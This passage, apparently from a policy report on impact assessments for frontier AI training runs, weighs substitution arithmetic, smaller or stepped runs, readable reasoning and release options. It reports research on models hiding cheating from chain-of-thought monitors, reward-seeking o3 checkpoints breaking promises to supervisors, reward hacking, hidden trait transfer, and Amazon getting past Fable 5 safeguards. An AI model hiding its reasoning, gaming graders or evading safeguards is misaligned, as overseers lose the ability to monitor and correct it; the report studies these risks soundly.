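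The Australian case *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019) concerned a proposed mine for coking coal, which is used to make steel. The company argued that steelmakers would otherwise get their coal from other mines. Judge Brian Preston of the New South Wales Land and Environment Court found that the company had not proved this, and he refused to approve the mine, partly because of its emissions. He also reasoned that an unacceptable impact does not become acceptable just because a hypothetical project elsewhere might cause it too. Other judges have been more receptive to such arguments. In 2016, Queensland's Court of Appeal let stand a finding that a mine would not add to global emissions, because buyers would otherwise burn coal from somewhere else.

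The value of s may be different for AI models. A developer that already has a comparable model can serve extra customers without training anything, as long as it has the chips, and it could rent the 50,000 that the example run no longer needed. That would push s above the figure for coal. But a rival's next model may depend on the model from the example run. Competitors copy one another's methods, train on one another's outputs and work faster because they are behind, so without the example run some of their models might arrive later or never.

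*WildEarth* is also a weaker precedent since *Seven County*, because a court might now let BLM treat the burning of the coal as a separate activity and leave it out of its analysis. But perfect substitution is no more plausible than before, and a developer that claims it (s = 1) should have to show why, as BLM should have.

### The arithmetic of not training

Let H be the expected harm from the example run and s the share of it that other models would cause instead. Not training then avoids

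H(1 − s) + the value of any delay.

If H is 100 units and s is 0.9, not training avoids 10 units before counting the delay. The delay can reduce harm by more than that. On the trend assumed in the baseline chapter, other models would match the new one's help to novices about eight months after its release. If better defences remove 2% of the original harm in each of those months, the 90 units that rivals cause would shrink by 16%, or 14.4 units, and not training would avoid 24.4 units in all.

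The strongest version of Anthropic's argument includes the further claim that the rival's model would be more harmful. If it would do r times as much harm, not training avoids H(1 − rs), again without counting the delay. With s = 0.9, this falls to zero when r is about 1.11, which means the rival's model is 11% more harmful. With the eight-month delay included, the rival's model would have to be about 32% more harmful to cancel the gain.

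| Share replaced | Rival's model | Delay | Harm avoided, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Equally harmful | None | 10 |
| 0.9 | Equally harmful | Eight months | 24 |
| 0.9 | 30% more harmful | None | −17 |
| 0.9 | 30% more harmful | Eight months | 2 |
| 0.5 | 30% more harmful | None | 35 |

The argument can therefore be right, but only for some combinations of numbers that its holders have not published.

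Substitution also applies to benefits. Suppose the example run would bring 80 units of benefit to the public and 100 of harm. If a rival's identical model would supply 90% of both, the run adds only 8 units of benefit and 10 of harm, and the world is still better off without it. Substitution by an identical model makes the decision less important, but it doesn't make a harmful project beneficial. A regulator should watch for a developer that claims all 80 units of benefit but only 10 of harm.

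The value of s also depends on who is deciding. Suppose two thirds of the replacement would come from developers under the same regulator. If that regulator refused every comparable run, s could fall from 0.9 to 0.3, and the harm avoided would rise from 10 to 70 units. Foreign developers would probably fill some of the gap, so 70 is an upper estimate. Still, the argument against one company pausing alone is much weaker when applied to a permit system that also binds its competitors. Williams and Freund make a related argument that if the problem is collective, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it does.

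Several kinds of evidence would help to estimate s. The easiest to get is how many months other developers took to match earlier leading models, measured separately for each kind of harm because the lag for hacking could be quite different from the lag for biology. A regulator could also ask rivals in confidence what runs they have planned and how many chips they have on order, which the applicant cannot find out. If a developer held back a model in the past, say for three months, investigators could check whether its would-be users, including criminals, moved to another one. The assessor should then publish a forecast that can be proved wrong, such as "another developer will release a model with the same hacking score by June".

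Precision matters most when s is high. If the evidence fits anything from 0.6 to 0.95, the harm avoided, before counting delay, could be anywhere from 40 units down to 5. That wide range is a good reason not to leave the estimate to the developer. Williams and Freund observe that if Anthropic had kept its pause commitment and relied on the escape clause, it would have had an incentive to call the marginal risk small even when it wasn't. A permit applicant would have the same incentive.

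Anthropic's new policy contains something close to a no-action chapter. If Anthropic judges the risk from the industry's models to be high and goes ahead partly because other companies' models pose similar risks, it must describe what it knows of those models' abilities and safeguards and how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of proceeding and what it has done to encourage regulation. When this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the report. But Anthropic does not have to estimate s or say whether a different training run would have done less harm.

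### What to compare

Once the developer has a forecast for the no-action alternative, it can compare that alternative with the other options using the same criteria. It should fix the criteria before it has results. Five criteria seem necessary for the example run, and the table applies them to the run as planned and to no run.

| Criterion | What to measure | The run as planned | No run |
|---|---|---|---|
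| Purpose served | Share of a fixed set of office, programming and research tasks that customers can complete | Forecast for the new model | Forecast for other models available by then |
| Risk | Expected harm after substitution, with the worst cases listed separately | Harm from misuse, theft and the model's own behaviour | Harm from the models that replace it |
| Cost | Money and electricity used, and benefits lost or delayed | About $225 million for chips, plus staff and data | Lost revenue; some tools arrive later |
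| Reversibility | What the developer could undo a year later | It could withdraw the model but not a stolen copy | It could still train, perhaps from further behind |
| Knowledge gained | Findings that would improve later decisions about safety | Tests on a more capable model | More staff time for research on existing models |

Reversibility needs its own row because two options can have the same average harm even if one leaves the developer free to change its mind and the other permanently puts a dangerous model in a thief's hands. Waiting usually keeps more choices open, but it is not perfectly reversible. *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* argues that if the West alone paused large training runs while the production of new computing hardware continued, the effects would be more ambiguous than those of a global pause that also covered hardware. Chips would keep accumulating,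 and the first run after the pause could be a much bigger jump.

The knowledge row is easy to inflate because developers learn something from every training run. It should include only findings that could change a later safety decision, such as whether a safeguard that works on today's models still works on a stronger one. Much of what developers learn is how to train the next model more cheaply, and that may well belong under risk.

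Adding the five rows into one score would be a mistake, because the total would depend on how the developer chose to weight them. If one option does worse than another on all five, the developer can reject it in a sentence. For the rest, it should say which difference decided the choice, so that a reader who cares more about stolen model weights than about $225 million can see where to disagree.

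## Alternatives in scale, architecture and training method

Before training begins, a developer can still make the model smaller, train it later, change how it reasons, or reward different behaviour. Some of these changes reduce the danger only by making the model less useful. A regulator should be more interested in those that might keep most of the usefulness, although there is less evidence for them.

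### A smaller run

A run with a tenth of the example's compute would use 10^25 FLOP for pretraining and 3×10^24 for reinforcement learning. It would occupy the 50,000 chips for 7.5 days instead of 75, and the chip cost would fall from $225 million to $22.5 million. If the developer shrank the model and the data by the same factor, the model would have about 1.3×10^11 active parameters. Generating each token would then take about a third as much compute, which would also make the model cheaper to run for anyone who stole it.

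The scaling law predicts a loss only about 0.05 higher for the smaller model, but that difference doesn't show whether the model can do customers' work. Released models are better evidence. As Kaplan reported, most of the Claude models of 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP and some of them led the field, so a general assistant may not need the planned 1.3×10^26 FLOP. However, "less than 10^26" could mean 9×10^25, and other developers may not know Anthropic's methods.

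Distillation, which trains a small model on answers written by a stronger one, can improve the small model's performance. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published a comparison in January 2025. Its reasoning model R1, with 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 47.0% after reinforcement learning, but 72.6% when trained on R1's answers instead, which closed nearly four fifths of the gap. That model needs almost as much computation per token as R1, which uses only 37 billion parameters at a time, but a distilled model with 14 billion parameters still scored 69.7%. These results are nearly two years old, and competition problems suit small models because they are short and need few facts.

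A distilled model needs a teacher, though. If the teacher were the example run's own model, the developer would already have done the training run it was trying to avoid. The student can also pick up the teacher's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues had a model that liked owls write lists of numbers. A second copy of the same base model, trained on those numbers, came to like owls too. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, but the effect disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

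Efficiency gains weaken the case for a compute limit over time. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance at predicting text halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a run with a tenth of the compute could match the full run's performance after about 27 months. If the halving time is now four months, it would take about 13. Choosing the smaller run therefore mostly delays the larger model's abilities rather than giving them up. To keep restricting the same level of ability, a regulator would have to lower the compute limit regularly or limit something else, as bills that cap the rate of growth in abilities would do.

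### Training in steps, or later

In a stepped run, the developer trains to an agreed point, tests the model, and continues only if someone decides it should. The first step of the example run could end at a tenth of pretraining, after about six days and $17 million, and the second could end at a third of pretraining, around day 19. Unlike ordinary checkpoint tests, which take place while training continues, a stepped run pauses training for the tests and the decision, so the run produces no stronger model while people are still arguing about the results.

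At $2.50 per chip-hour, 50,000 idle chips cost $3 million a day, so two pauses of two weeks would add $84 million, over a third of the original price. The developer could reduce this by using the chips to serve customers during the pauses. It would also need to lease the chips in stages, or it would have paid for the last stage before the first decision.

A test after one step can still miss problems that appear in the next, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy network. A developer that has spent $58 million by day 19 will also be inclined to find the results acceptable. Writing down beforehand which results would end the run helps counter that bias but does little to catch problems that appear later.

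Delay looks like the simplest alternative, and the assessment should define it as training a model with the same abilities later. If the compute needed for a given ability halves in eight months, a developer that waits that long can get the planned model for about $112 million less. Hospitals would also have eight more months to prepare, which removes 16 of every 100 units of harm on the earlier assumption of 2% a month. But if the developer waits and then uses the full 1.3×10^26 FLOP, it will get a model that would take twice as much compute to train today.

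Customers would lose eight months of whatever good the model does. The 16 units also depend on defenders using the time, and the delay would achieve much less if hospitals installed no more patches in those months than they would have anyway.

### More training for an existing model, or several narrower ones

The developer could also skip pretraining and spend the planned 3×10^25 FLOP on reinforcement learning for a model it already has. This would take at least 17 days and cost about $51 million. According to Kaplan's figures, the three Sonnet models improved with almost no change in pretraining loss, which suggests that reinforcement learning can improve a model considerably.

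This option appeals to an assessor because the starting model already exists. They can run the hacking and biology tests on it now and see how customers have already misused it. However, every new ability would come from the stage of training that forecasters understand least, which is also the stage most likely to produce bad behavior.

Another option is to divide the planned reinforcement learning among three copies of one pretrained model, training one on office work, one on programming and one on research, with 10^25 FLOP each. Most customers would then use a model that had no reinforcement learning on programming, and so had less training in the skills needed to find security flaws. The programming model would still be dangerous, but the developer could offer it only to a smaller group of customers whose identities it had checked.

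The main difficulty is that the jobs overlap. A researcher wants a model that can write code to analyse data, and an office assistant may need to write a script to sort ten thousand invoices. The three copies also share most of what they learned in pretraining, so a thief who stole the office model could train it to program. Removing hazardous text from the pretraining data would reduce some dangers but hardly this one, because the model's usefulness depends on ordinary programming text.

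### Reasoning that people can read

Reasoning models work through hard tasks by writing notes, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These notes are mostly in ordinary language, so a person or an automated monitor can read them and notice, for instance, a plan to cheat on a test. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that OpenAI thinks such a monitor would probably have caught its agents' unsanctioned activity in the Hugging Face incident if it had been running.

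*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several leading developers and institutes, explains why the notes a model writes while reasoning can be informative. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass each token through a fixed stack of layers from bottom to top. A result from the top can return to the bottom only if the model writes it out as a token and reads that token back in. Long reasoning therefore has to pass through the notes at some point. On easier tasks the model can manage without notes and writes them only because it has a tendency to, which later training could remove.

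*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) measures this as opaque serial depth, the amount of computation a model can do one step after another without passing through readable text. If each layer counts as one step, a model with 100 layers has a depth of about 100. Looping each token through the same layers eight times raises it to 800. A design that carries its hidden state forward over 1,000 positions without turning it into words reaches 100,000.

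*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) provides an algorithm that computes an upper bound on a given network's opaque serial depth. A developer could therefore put this bound in the project description before training starts, which it can't do for most safety properties. The bound limits what a model could work out unseen and doesn't measure what the model actually does. Still, the paper argues that models capable of much hidden reasoning will more easily stop writing down bad intentions.

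Hidden reasoning is attractive because it needs far fewer steps than written reasoning. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (Ferreira, Aziz and Titov, 2026) compared the two in a model of about a billion parameters. On school mathematics, written reasoning scored 61.9%, two versions of hidden reasoning scored 55.5% and 56.1%, and answering immediately scored 25.5%. On common-sense questions, hidden reasoning did slightly better than written reasoning, and answering immediately did best.

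They then tested whether a monitor could detect when a model had changed its answer because of a hint from the user. The most consistent monitor was a small classifier that read the model's internal activations as the model answered. It worked whether the reasoning was written or hidden, so hidden reasoning was not necessarily harder to monitor. But the classifier had been trained on labelled examples of that behaviour, and no such examples exist for dangers nobody has thought of, which a person reading written reasoning might still notice.

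A few designs fall between the two. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) examines a model that drafts a whole passage and then revises it several times. The paper finds that the model keeps most of the transparency of written reasoning, but warns that this may not last if developers train later models of this type with a lot of reinforcement learning on outcomes.

Frontier models' notes seem to be getting harder to read. OpenAI reported a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use the notes of GPT-6 Astra, which can also do many more tasks without notes. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" than its past models, though still legible. Journalists have reported that Astra uses a looped design, which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. Davies and Bearman point out that OpenAI drew heavy criticism for Astra's lower readability but released the model anyway.

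Developers can partly repair the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to keep its notes short, after which an AI judge's rating of the notes' completeness and clarity on hard science questions fell from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. They then rewarded notes that made the model's own output easier to predict. If an answer has probability 0.8 after its own notes but 0.2 on average after the notes from all attempts at the same question, the reward is log(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, divided by the answer's length in tokens.

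This repair recovered 56% of the lost score while keeping 80% of the reduction in length. If the first training had cut the notes from 10,000 tokens to 6,000, the repaired model would write about 6,800, or 13% more than the shortened version. The method doesn't use any monitor's verdict, so it doesn't reward the model for fooling a particular monitor.

A second experiment was less reassuring. It started with a smaller model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide this in its notes. A monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating before the repair and 37.4% afterwards, with false alarms on only 3.9% of honest attempts. That is a big improvement, but the monitor still missed most of the cheating.

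Korbak and colleagues accept that notes can look harmless while the real reasoning happens elsewhere, and that a fixed commitment to today's kind of notes might rule out something better. They suggest that developers consider going back to an earlier checkpoint if readability falls during training. For the example run, "kept readable" could mean an ordinary transformer without loops, no rewards or penalties for statements about intentions in the notes, a test of the notes at every checkpoint, and permission to return to an earlier one. These measures would not ensure that the notes reflect the model's real reasoning, but they would give a monitor some evidence to examine.

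### A model that doesn't act

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a larger change in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). They argue that the worst dangers come from agents, systems that plan and act on their own to pursue goals. Their alternative, Scientist AI, would have no goals of its own. One part would form theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, with a probability for each answer. Scientists could ask it which of two drugs is more likely to work, and it would take no further action after answering.

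Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* makes the classic objection to such designs. An agent can choose what to look up and which experiment to run next, so it will tend to give better answers and save its users work. Customers and developers will then prefer agents. Someone could also turn a good question-answerer into an agent fairly easily, for example by asking which command is most likely to open a hospital's database, running the command, reporting the result and asking again.

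The 2025 paper presents a design and a research plan, but no trained system whose scores a regulator could compare with the example run's. A design at that stage would fail the feasibility test for a run that starts next month. It would also not serve most of the example run's purpose, which includes running code for up to a day without a human check.

Bengio and colleagues also suggest using the system as a guardrail that would estimate the probability that an agent's next action will cause harm, and block the action if that probability is too high. This is closer to mitigation than to an alternative. The threshold would have to be very low, because an agent that took 10,000 actions a day, each with a one in 100,000 chance of serious harm, would cause serious harm on nearly one day in ten.

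### How much reinforcement learning, and of what kind

In reinforcement learning, a grader is the program or person that scores a model's attempts. A model that tries to do what its developers want and one that tries to please the grader will behave identically as long as the developers and the grader agree. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two kinds of model apart.

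The researchers wrote thousands of fake documents, such as news articles and company memos, in which the grader prefers one thing and the developer's leadership prefers the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on versions with the preferences swapped. If each copy follows the preferences of the grader in its documents, the model gives more weight to the grader than to its developer. The researchers checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please one party or another. On short programming tasks, it identified the right party each time.

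The most important results come from checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, saved during a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then finds that it can't finish the task without the tool.

| Checkpoint | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks it if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
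|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The researchers also tested preferences with no moral content, such as whether code uses single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the grader's influence again grew during training, while preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that the trend was stronger in some sets than in others.

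These findings matter to the rest of an impact assessment because a model that behaves well when it believes someone is grading honesty will also do well on a safety test. The developer could then run every planned test and learn mostly how the model behaves when tested. However, all the o3 results come from one training run, and customers never used those checkpoints. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a course project from December, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. One course project isn't conclusive, but the effect may well depend on how much reinforcement learning a model gets and on what tasks.

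A habit can spread even if nobody rewards it directly. Suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts, and that these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50% of the time. If training reinforces attempts in proportion to their success, the share after one round is

0.1 × 0.6 / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.5) ≈ 11.8%.

After 20 rounds it is 81%. Biologists use the Price equation to track traits like this. In the equation's simplest form, the change in a trait's average equals the trait's covariance with success divided by average success. Here that is 0.009/0.51, or about 1.8 percentage points.

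*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning. In a simulated model with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, traits correlated with success became more common even though the reward did not include them, and traits correlated with failure became rarer. The paper also tests the equation on small language models.

Teun van der Weij and colleagues have a similar aim in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026). Their framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies which training pressures make a trait more common, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. Earlier arguments about these pressures were mostly qualitative. *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study one possible pressure and presents the hypothesis that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking, or acting to please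 the grader, more likely.

The arithmetic above shows why this could happen. Each round multiplies the odds of thinking about the grader by 1.2, so they grow about 38-fold over 20 rounds. A shortcut that works on only one kind of task, but succeeds there 70% of the time, has its odds multiplied by 1.4 in each round that uses that task. If all 20 rounds do, the shortcut's odds grow about 840-fold and it easily becomes the more common strategy. If the rounds are split evenly among ten kinds of task, each with a different shortcut, each shortcut applies in only two rounds and its odds roughly double. Thinking about the grader helps on all ten kinds, so its odds still grow about 38-fold.

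This would be awkward for developers, because the usual fix for a model that learns a narrow trick is to train it on more kinds of task. One alternative is to reward good conduct directly. OpenAI trained a model with reinforcement learning on realistic conversations, in settings from health to law, that tested traits such as honesty and openness to correction. It did better on over 80% of more than 50 tests than a model that had the same amount of training without those conversations. But Højmark and colleagues would presumably warn that a model that optimizes only for graders' approval could learn to pass those tests too.

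Punishing a model each time a monitor catches it cheating can teach it to cheat less visibly. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, which the developer removes after training. Removing them can also stop kinds of cheating that the monitor never detected. The results so far cover only small models and simple monitors.

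The developer could use less reinforcement learning. Cutting the example run's 3×10^25 FLOP to 10^25 would save 12 days and about $35 million. It would probably also make the model considerably less capable, judging by Kaplan's comparison of o3 with GPT-4.5. Nobody has published a curve that shows how reward-seeking grows with compute, so the developer can't say how much safer the model would be.

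The developer can at least measure the problem as training proceeds. Højmark and colleagues train each copy on about 20 million tokens. For the example model, the 6ND formula gives 4.8×10^19 FLOP per copy, which is 33 chip-hours, or $83 at the assumed price. Writing the documents and running the tests would cost more, but a developer with a $225 million budget could afford to run the test at every checkpoint.

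### Four options for the example run

The table compares four of these options on the five criteria from the previous chapter. "Measured" means that there is a result from an existing model, and "estimated" means that the figure or ranking is based on a calculation or on results from other models.

| Criterion | Full run | A tenth of the compute | Post-training an existing model | Full run, reasoning kept readable |
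|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose served | Estimated: the highest scores | Estimated: lower scores, though perhaps high enough | Measured: today's scores, as a rough minimum | Estimated: close to the full run |
| Risk | Unknown: may include abilities no tested model has | Estimated: nearer to that of models already in use | Unknown: known dangers plus whatever the new training adds | Unknown: similar abilities, but monitors should catch more |
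| Cost | Estimated: $225 million for chips | Estimated: $22.5 million | Estimated: $51 million | Estimated: $225 million, plus longer answers |
| Reversibility | Estimated: the developer can withdraw the model but not a stolen copy | Estimated: the same, and a stolen copy is cheaper to run | Estimated: customers can go back to the old version | Estimated: as for the full run, since a thief could train the readable notes away |
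| Knowledge gained | Unknown: depends on what the tests find | Estimated: better forecasts for a larger run | Estimated: how more reinforcement learning changes a familiar model | Estimated: whether notes stay readable at this scale |

Only one of the twenty cells is measured, and three of the four in the risk row are unknown. If a developer filled in every cell now, most of the numbers would be invented, so it would do better to spend money measuring the cells that the choice depends on. For a few million dollars, it could give an existing model a day or two of extra reinforcement learning and test whether it does better on customers' tasks.

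The developer should first have to explain why it rejects the third column, by naming the tasks on which the improved existing model would fall short. If the shortfall is a few points on office work, the other $174 million would buy very little and would bring a risk that nobody has measured. The developer could treat the small run in the second column as a trial rather than an alternative to the first column, and ask for permission to go further once it has the results.

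If the run goes ahead at full size, the choice between the options in the first and last columns is mainly about money. A developer that spent $300 million a year answering customers would pay about $40 million more if its answers were 13% longer. It might refuse to pay this if its rivals didn't have to, and Davies and Bearman think fear of that disadvantage holds back developers who value readable notes. A regulator could remove this reason for refusing by asking every applicant for the option in the last column.

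## Alternatives in how the model is released

The example run could lead to very different amounts of harm depending on whether the developer lets customers send requests to the model or publishes the weights. The developer in the example plans to let its staff use the model first and then sell access through its own servers. Its assessment should compare that plan with narrower and wider releases.

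### Before training or after

A general assistant that never left the laboratory would not serve the stated purpose. The developer has to make several decisions before training that depend on how it intends to release the model. It needs a secure data centre if it plans to keep the weights private. If it plans to publish them, it may want to remove dangerous biology from the training text, because it can't filter users' requests later.

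How the model is released also determines the developer's income. If two million customers each brought in $25 a month after running costs, the developer would recover the $225 million cost of the chips in four and a half months. If it could sell only to 50 partners, each bringing in $100,000 a month, it would need 45 months. A regulator that approved the run on the forecast of two million customers, then allowed sales only to the partners, would give the developer a strong reason to press for a wider release.

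Developers can reply that it makes little sense to decide how to release a model before anyone has tested it. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because its hacking abilities were stronger than any safeguards then available, and few people could have specified those abilities before training.

A sensible compromise is to assess a stated range of releases first and choose one later. As with the Rochdale envelope, the first assessment would predict the effects of the most harmful release in the range. Once the model exists, the developer would propose one release and the regulator would decide on it using the test results. American environmental law has a similar practice, tiering, in which a broad statement covers a programme and narrower ones cover later decisions. The range for the example run goes from tests only to a hosted service, so publishing the weights would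 need a new assessment.

The first permit should specify which test results would rule out which releases, because the developer will have spent its money by the time of the second decision.

### Five levels of access

| Release | Who could misuse the model | Who could copy or alter it | Benefits lost | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | The testers | The developer, or a thief | Nearly all, apart from what the tests teach | Yes, unless someone has stolen the weights |
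| Internal use | Staff; the model may also do damage on its own | The developer, or a thief | Whatever customers would have gained | It can end access, but the next model may already depend on the work |
| Selected partners | Partners' staff, or anyone who takes over their accounts | The developer, or a thief; partners could train other models on its answers | Most direct use by the public | It can end access, but partners keep what they learned |
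| Hosted service with safeguards | Any customer who gets past the safeguards | The same, with many more people able to collect answers | Harmless requests that the safeguards block; use on private servers | It can end access, but not reverse attacks or recover copied answers |
| Open weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Anyone | Income from exclusive access | No |

Imitation is a problem for hosted models because other developers can collect their answers and use them to build similar models. The House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) cite federal findings that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and replicate their abilities.

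A developer can also combine levels. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced one model under two names. The public got Fable 5, which passed questions on some dangerous topics to a weaker model. A small group of defenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted.

### Use inside the company

A model that only the developer's staff can use still needs an impact assessment, even though people often call it unreleased, just as a factory that made goods only for its owner would still need a permit. Anthropic, for example, began using an early version of Mythos Preview to find flaws in other people's software in February 2026, two months before it launched the partner programme.

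Staff may have access that no customer gets. Developers keep versions of their models that don't refuse requests, for testing and other purposes. A model used by engineers may also be able to read the company's code, start training runs or reach the computers that store the weights. If it does something wrong inside the company, customers and outside researchers aren't there to notice.

The risk is greatest when the model helps build its successor. It might write the training software, choose the data or grade the successor's answers, and the successor could inherit a fault that nobody has found in the first model. The owl experiment suggests that checking the training data by eye might not reveal the fault.

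Faster research also leaves everyone else less time to prepare. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. Suppose hospitals expect a year between large advances in hacking ability. If internal use of the example model cuts that to six months, they lose half their preparation time even though no outsider has used the model.

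Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes that outside experts test large models for four dangers, including automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block deployment of a model that failed. But unless the law counted internal use as deployment, any developer, including Anthropic, which Amodei runs, could keep using a blocked model to build the next one.

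In the example run's description, staff can use the model, but it is barred from the developer's own training systems. The developer would give up a lot under this rule, since faster research may be the most valuable thing the model could offer it. The rule would also be hard to enforce, because an engineer could ask the model for code in one window and paste it into the training program in another.

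### Defenders first

Project Glasswing is the best-documented case of a restricted release. Anthropic launched it on 7 April 2026 to give selected organisations Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar model. By late May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand flaws that they rated high or critical in severity. With Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

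Anthropic also searched open-source software, much of which depends on volunteer maintainers. Fixing flaws there has gone much more slowly. Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November, which include flaws found by its other models:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, some without review | 5,087 |
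| Patched | 629 |

*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports a harsher count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, or 0.6% of the 37,966. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), Garrity adds that between early September and early November, Anthropic recorded nearly 12,000 new findings but only 15 new fixes.

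KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, explains the difference between the totals. The 217 are ledger entries marked "fixed", while the 629 include patches by maintainers who never replied to Anthropic. Neither number includes fixes that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco made in their own products. KIberblick also notes that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data.

The 0.6% figure seems too harsh, because maintainers can't fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. They had patched 12% of the 5,087 reported flaws, which is still low and no better than in May, when they had patched 75 of the 530 most serious ones (14%). Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 reports and rated another six as low severity. Anthropic's 94% accuracy figure applies only to findings that outside firms reviewed.

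In April, Mahmood told a congressional committee that China's best AI was generally considered about seven months behind America's. By September, according to the House committees, an American developer had reported that a new open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview. By that measure, the restricted release gave defenders a head start of only about five months.

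An assessor should therefore forecast how many flaws defenders will have fixed by the time attackers get a comparable model, which matters much more than how many flaws defenders find. For the example run, this would favour partners who can repair their own code, along with funding for volunteer maintainers. A developer can also help defenders without restricting access. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch over 2,100 flaws.

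### Switching off a hosted model

Fable 5 went on sale on 9 June 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Who pulls the plug* (2026) reports that at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees. To comply, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. A script by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), which sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute, stopped getting replies at 9:59 pm, less than five hours after the order. Customers got Fable 5 back on 1 July, with extra safeguards against hacking.

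The decision was less orderly than the shutdown. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had shown officials how it got past some of the safeguards. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the release several times and heard no objection. Anthropic replied that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already offered the abilities Amazon had demonstrated. This was an argument about marginal risk, which the two sides could have had before 9 June if they had agreed on a baseline.

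### The case for open weights

Researchers who have the weights can look inside a model, retrain it, and repeat one another's experiments on a copy that no company can change. Anwar and colleagues needed an open model to study readable reasoning, and vigji needed one to try to reproduce reward-seeking. Users of a hosted model, by contrast, depend on the developer's goodwill. Goldman (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic had covertly limited how well Fable 5 could help with AI research and reversed the policy a day after launch.

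Open weights also make it easier to compete with the largest developers. DoorDash, an American delivery company, gave harder programming tasks to Fable 5 and other tasks to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to ComplexDiscovery, DoorDash found that the pair performed better and cost less than its previous combination of two Anthropic models. Even critics in Congress accept that such models can offer competitive abilities, lower costs and more customisation (House Select Committee on China, *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, 2026).

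A downloaded model keeps working when a hosted one becomes unavailable. Fable 5's customers could only wait or switch in response to the June order, while a hospital running a model on its own computers could have kept using it. The hospital could also have kept its patients' records on site.

The most important argument may be about power. If a few companies control the best models, they can decide who uses them, and so can any government able to give those companies orders. Amodei warns that powerful AI could help a government or another group seize or entrench power. Supporters of open weights can answer that opposition parties, journalists and small countries will then need good models too, and shouldn't have to ask an American company for access. Project Glasswing illustrates this concern, since Anthropic chose the partners and a small software firm outside the programme had to do without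 Mythos Preview.

### What nobody can take back

The strongest argument against open weights is that the developer can't correct a mistake. The House committees point out that someone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. The American company Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot AI, and the public learned this only after an independent developer worked it out, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026).

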